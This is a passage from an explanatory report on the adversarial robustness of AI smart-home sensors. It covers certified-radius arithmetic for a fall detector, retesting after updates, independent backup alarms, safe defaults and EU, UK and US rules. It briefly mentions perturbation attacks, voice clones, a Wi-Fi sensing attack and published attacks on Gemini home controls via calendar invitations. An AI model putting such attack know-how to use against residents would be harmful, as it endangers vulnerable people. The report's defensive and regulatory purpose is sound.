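‖δ‖ < R, where R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here ‖δ‖ is the total size of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645. With only two labels, p₂ is at most 1 − p₁ and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

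Take the fall detector that reads 300 accelerometer values, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 g. If the model calls 95% of the noisy copies a fall, then

R = 0.1 × 1.645 ≈ 0.16

An attacker who spreads a change of this size evenly can move each reading by 0.16/√300, or less than 0.01 g. The attacker in the earlier example moved every reading by 0.1, for a total change of 0.1 × √300 ≈ 1.73. That is more than ten times the certified size, so the guarantee does not cover the attack.

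Adding more noise would extend the guarantee to larger changes, if the model could still recognise falls. Covering a change of 1.73 with the same 95% agreement would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.05 g. Noise that strong would hide many of the peaks above 1.4 g that the detector described earlier looks for.

Developers also have to estimate p₁ from a limited number of noisy copies. If the model labels all of 1,000 copies "fall", they can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 0.25. If all of 100,000 copies get that label, R rises only to about 0.38. A detector that scores a new window every second would have to run its model 1,000 times a second for the smaller guarantee, which would be demanding for a battery-powered sensor.

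Changes in real sound and radio signals can exceed the certified size even without a sophisticated attack. If a 500 Hz tone reaches the microphone a thousandth of a second late, each peak arrives where a trough would have been. By the measure in the formula, the change is then twice as large as the tone, but a listener would notice no difference. The GRAW attack on Wi-Fi sensing altered parts of the signal by more than half their strength, and a towel over a camera changes nearly every pixel.

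A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. The smoothed model may consistently mistake a certain kind of fall for sitting down. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test recordings for which the answer is both correct and guaranteed. An honest advertisement would also put the size R in ordinary terms, such as "any combination of changes to the readings smaller than 0.01 g each".

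### Why results go out of date

A test result applies only to the software version tested. An update can fix a weakness or introduce a new one without the owner noticing. Many assistants run part of their model on the manufacturer's servers, where the manufacturer can replace it without changing the version number on the device. The sample claim therefore gives two version numbers.

A manufacturer can save its attack recordings and replay them automatically against every new version of the model. This catches updates that reopen an old weakness. But the testers tuned those recordings to the old model, and perturbations tuned to one model often fail against another, even one of the same design. A new version may therefore look much safer than it is until testers tune new attacks to it.

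The European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new version and repeat the security tests. It requires the companies that run these systems to tell users before updating a model.

Test results can also go out of date even if the product doesn't change. Voice cloning tools now need only seconds of speech, and a voice check that hasn't changed since 2023 now has to detect better clones. A resilience claim should include the date of the test, and perhaps an expiry date.

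### Keeping residents safe when the model is wrong

Making the model more robust is only one way to protect someone who has fallen. Suppose that an attacker makes a fall detector miss 90% of falls, and that the resident also has a pendant with its own mobile connection, which gets help after 70% of falls. If the two fail independently, the chance that nobody learns of a fall is

0.90 × 0.30 = 27%

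Without the pendant, halving the detector's miss rate would leave 45% of falls unnoticed. The figures are illustrative, and an unconscious person cannot press a button, but adding a cheap second alarm can reduce unnoticed falls more than a large improvement in the model.

The alarm has to be independent of the detector. A pendant that sends its alert through the same hub, broadband line or account can fail along with the detector, just as sensors that share a hub can fail together. If the person who controls the account is the danger, the alarm also needs a different owner.

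| Function | When sensing fails or looks doubtful | Manual control | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front door | Stays locked from outside | Key outside, plain handle inside | Door contact wired to its own siren |
| Heating | Holds a moderate temperature | Switch on the boiler or thermostat | Fixed limits that no remote command can change |
| Fall detection | Warns that it is not working | Pendant or pull cord | Direct mobile connection to a relative or call centre |
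| Fire detection | Loses phone alerts only | Test button | Smoke alarms that sound without the hub |

A safe default for one danger can make another worse. If a lock opens whenever its software fails, a burglar can cut the power and walk in, but if it stays shut, it may trap people in a fire. A lock that stays shut but has a mechanical handle on the inside solves both problems, and the handle works even when the sensors or rules fail.

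A default also determines what a hub reports when data stop arriving. If the hub reports "no movement" after losing contact with its sensor, a daughter checking on her father may think he is resting. "No data since 14:10" would give her a reason to telephone him.

Permissions tend to grow without anyone choosing this. According to Google, connecting Google Home to the Gemini phone app lets Gemini control every home and device that the user's account can control, including devices added later. Someone who connects it to operate lamps and later adds a heater therefore also gives Gemini control of the heater. A safer product would ask for permission again for each new kind of device.

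Logs help people work out what went wrong after an incident. A useful log records the score, threshold and software version for each model decision, and the account or message that each command came from. Keeping a short sample of the original signal around each alarm would also help. These records reveal when people come and go, so the household should be able to see who has opened them.

Google is unusually direct about its assistant's limits. It describes Gemini's home controls as "for convenience only, not safety- or security-critical purposes" and tells users not to rely on Gemini for requests that could cause injury or harm if they fail to start or stop. Willison quoted the same advice in November 2024, so it predates the published attacks that used calendar invitations and notifications.

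The advice is sound, but residents have to follow it themselves. The same help page lists heaters, air conditioning and power sockets among the things Gemini can switch, and a heater that stays off in January is a safety risk for a frail person. Google blocks some actions itself, such as unlocking a door, but Gemini skips any step in a routine that Gemini does not support. A household that relies on a bedtime routine should therefore check that each device has responded.

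### What laws, standards and labels require

As of December 2026, the main European, British and American rules for smart home products set no maximum success rate for attacks that deceive a model. Most deal with conventional security, such as passwords, software updates and the reporting of flaws. That is a reasonable place to start, given how intruders have got into homes.

| Law, standard or label | Compulsory? | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover deceiving a model? |
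|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Reporting duties apply; most other duties start on 11 December 2027 | Only through general duties to manage risk |
| UK product security regime | Yes | In force since 29 April 2024 | No |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Published in 2020, revised in 2024 | No |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | No | Consultation under way; labels expected in 2027 | Tests not final; the baseline behind them does not |
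| ETSI EN 304 223 | No, unless a law or contract requires it | Adopted on 8 December 2025 | Yes, but without a pass mark |
| EU AI Act | Yes | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems |

### Conventional product security

The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all connected products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*). This duty also covers products that were already on sale, but the Act's design requirements apply to those products only if the manufacturer makes a "substantial modification" after 11 December 2027.

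Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) quotes the definition of a "substantial modification", a change that affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Retraining a fall detector on new data might not count, because the detector's purpose stays the same, even though retraining could change which attacks work.

The design requirements are broad. The text reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) calls for security appropriate to the risks, secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale. Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Regulators and courts have not yet decided how this definition applies to attacks on machine learning, but it would seem to cover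 a cloned voice that opens a lock from a metre away and probably not a perturbation that works only on an edited audio file.

Under the Act, manufacturers may assess ordinary products themselves. Home assistants, smart locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarm systems fall into a stricter category, Class I of the Act's "important" products. According to Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*, manufacturers may assess Class I products themselves only if they follow recognised standards or an approved certification scheme. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them.

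Those standards are late. The first one to support the Act appeared on 18 November 2026 (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). ETSI finished final drafts of 17 product standards in August, including ones for home assistants and wearables, according to Lupa.cz's *CRA se blíží. Připraveni na něj nejsme*. These drafts still needed consultation, approval and official listing before manufacturers could rely on them to show compliance.

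UK law requires much less. Under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations, manufacturers must not ship products with a shared or easily guessed default password, must publish a way to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period for updates. A camera that meets all three rules could still mistake a printed photograph for a resident.

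The three British rules come from the start of ETSI EN 303 645, the older and more widely used standard for consumer devices. The rest of the standard includes provisions on protecting communication, deleting personal data and checking input data. The input checks reject malformed data that could make software misbehave, so an adversarial recording would pass them because it is a well-formed sound file. The standard does help with resilience in the wider sense by recommending that devices keep working locally when the network fails.

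The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label run by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The programme began in 2023 and stalled when its first lead administrator withdrew in December 2025. The FCC appointed the ioXt Alliance as a replacement in April 2026 (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). Geller (2026) reports in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* that the FCC scheduled its proposals on the label's design, renewal and enforcement for official publication on 23 November. The 30-day comment period would run until 23 December.

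The FCC still has to consult on the technical tests, which ioXt released on 26 October. Communications of the ACM reported earlier that the tests would follow a baseline from NIST, the US standards institute. That baseline lists outcomes for the whole product, such as access control, data protection and updates, but resistance to adversarial examples is not among them (NIST, 2022). ioXt's Grace Burkard says in *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark* (Collins, 2026) that laboratories will test the phone app and cloud services as well as the device, but that the mark cannot be a 100% guarantee.

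The FCC proposes that manufacturers renew the label every three years and list what they have changed, according to Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). A product updated monthly would go through about 36 versions between renewals. The FCC also proposes spot checks on labelled products and extra checks after an incident, which could catch some of the changes. The label gives manufacturers no legal immunity, so a company that overstates its security could still be sued.

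### Rules that mention deceived models

ETSI's EN 304 223 is the standard closest to this subject. It requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failures. It also requires security testing before release. In ETSI's wording, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|
| Test the system's security before release | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
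| Grant only the permissions the system needs | Build in human oversight |
| Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs for anomalies |
| Explain limitations and likely failures to users | Retest after a major update |

The standard does not say which attacks to try, how many times, or what success rate is acceptable. A manufacturer could test its voice lock against ten crude voice clones and report that it had done a security test. The requirement to explain likely failures may be more useful to residents. The maker of a fall detector, for example, would have to say that someone who slides slowly down a wall may not trigger it. Developers must also tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell users. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite such controls.

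The EU AI Act's robustness rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, that includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls "adversarial examples". The Act sets no numerical standard. Lupa.cz reports that a change in July 2026 moved the rules' starting date to December 2027 for some high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and toys.

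Most home sensing, such as a model that dims the lights or steers a vacuum, is not high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses also excludes systems that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, as many face-recognition locks do. A doorbell that identifies passers-by without their involvement is harder to classify because it resembles remote identification, which is on the list.

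The rules for a fall detector can depend on how its manufacturer sells it. If it is sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the AI Act treats the model as high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Cyber Trust Mark then do not apply, because both exclude medical devices regulated under other rules. If similar hardware is sold as a presence sensor that "can also detect falls", the AI Act's stricter duty to resist deception may never apply, though a family may rely on it just as much. Buyers can check the instructions for the product's stated purpose. A statement that it is not a medical or emergency device is more informative than a label on the box.
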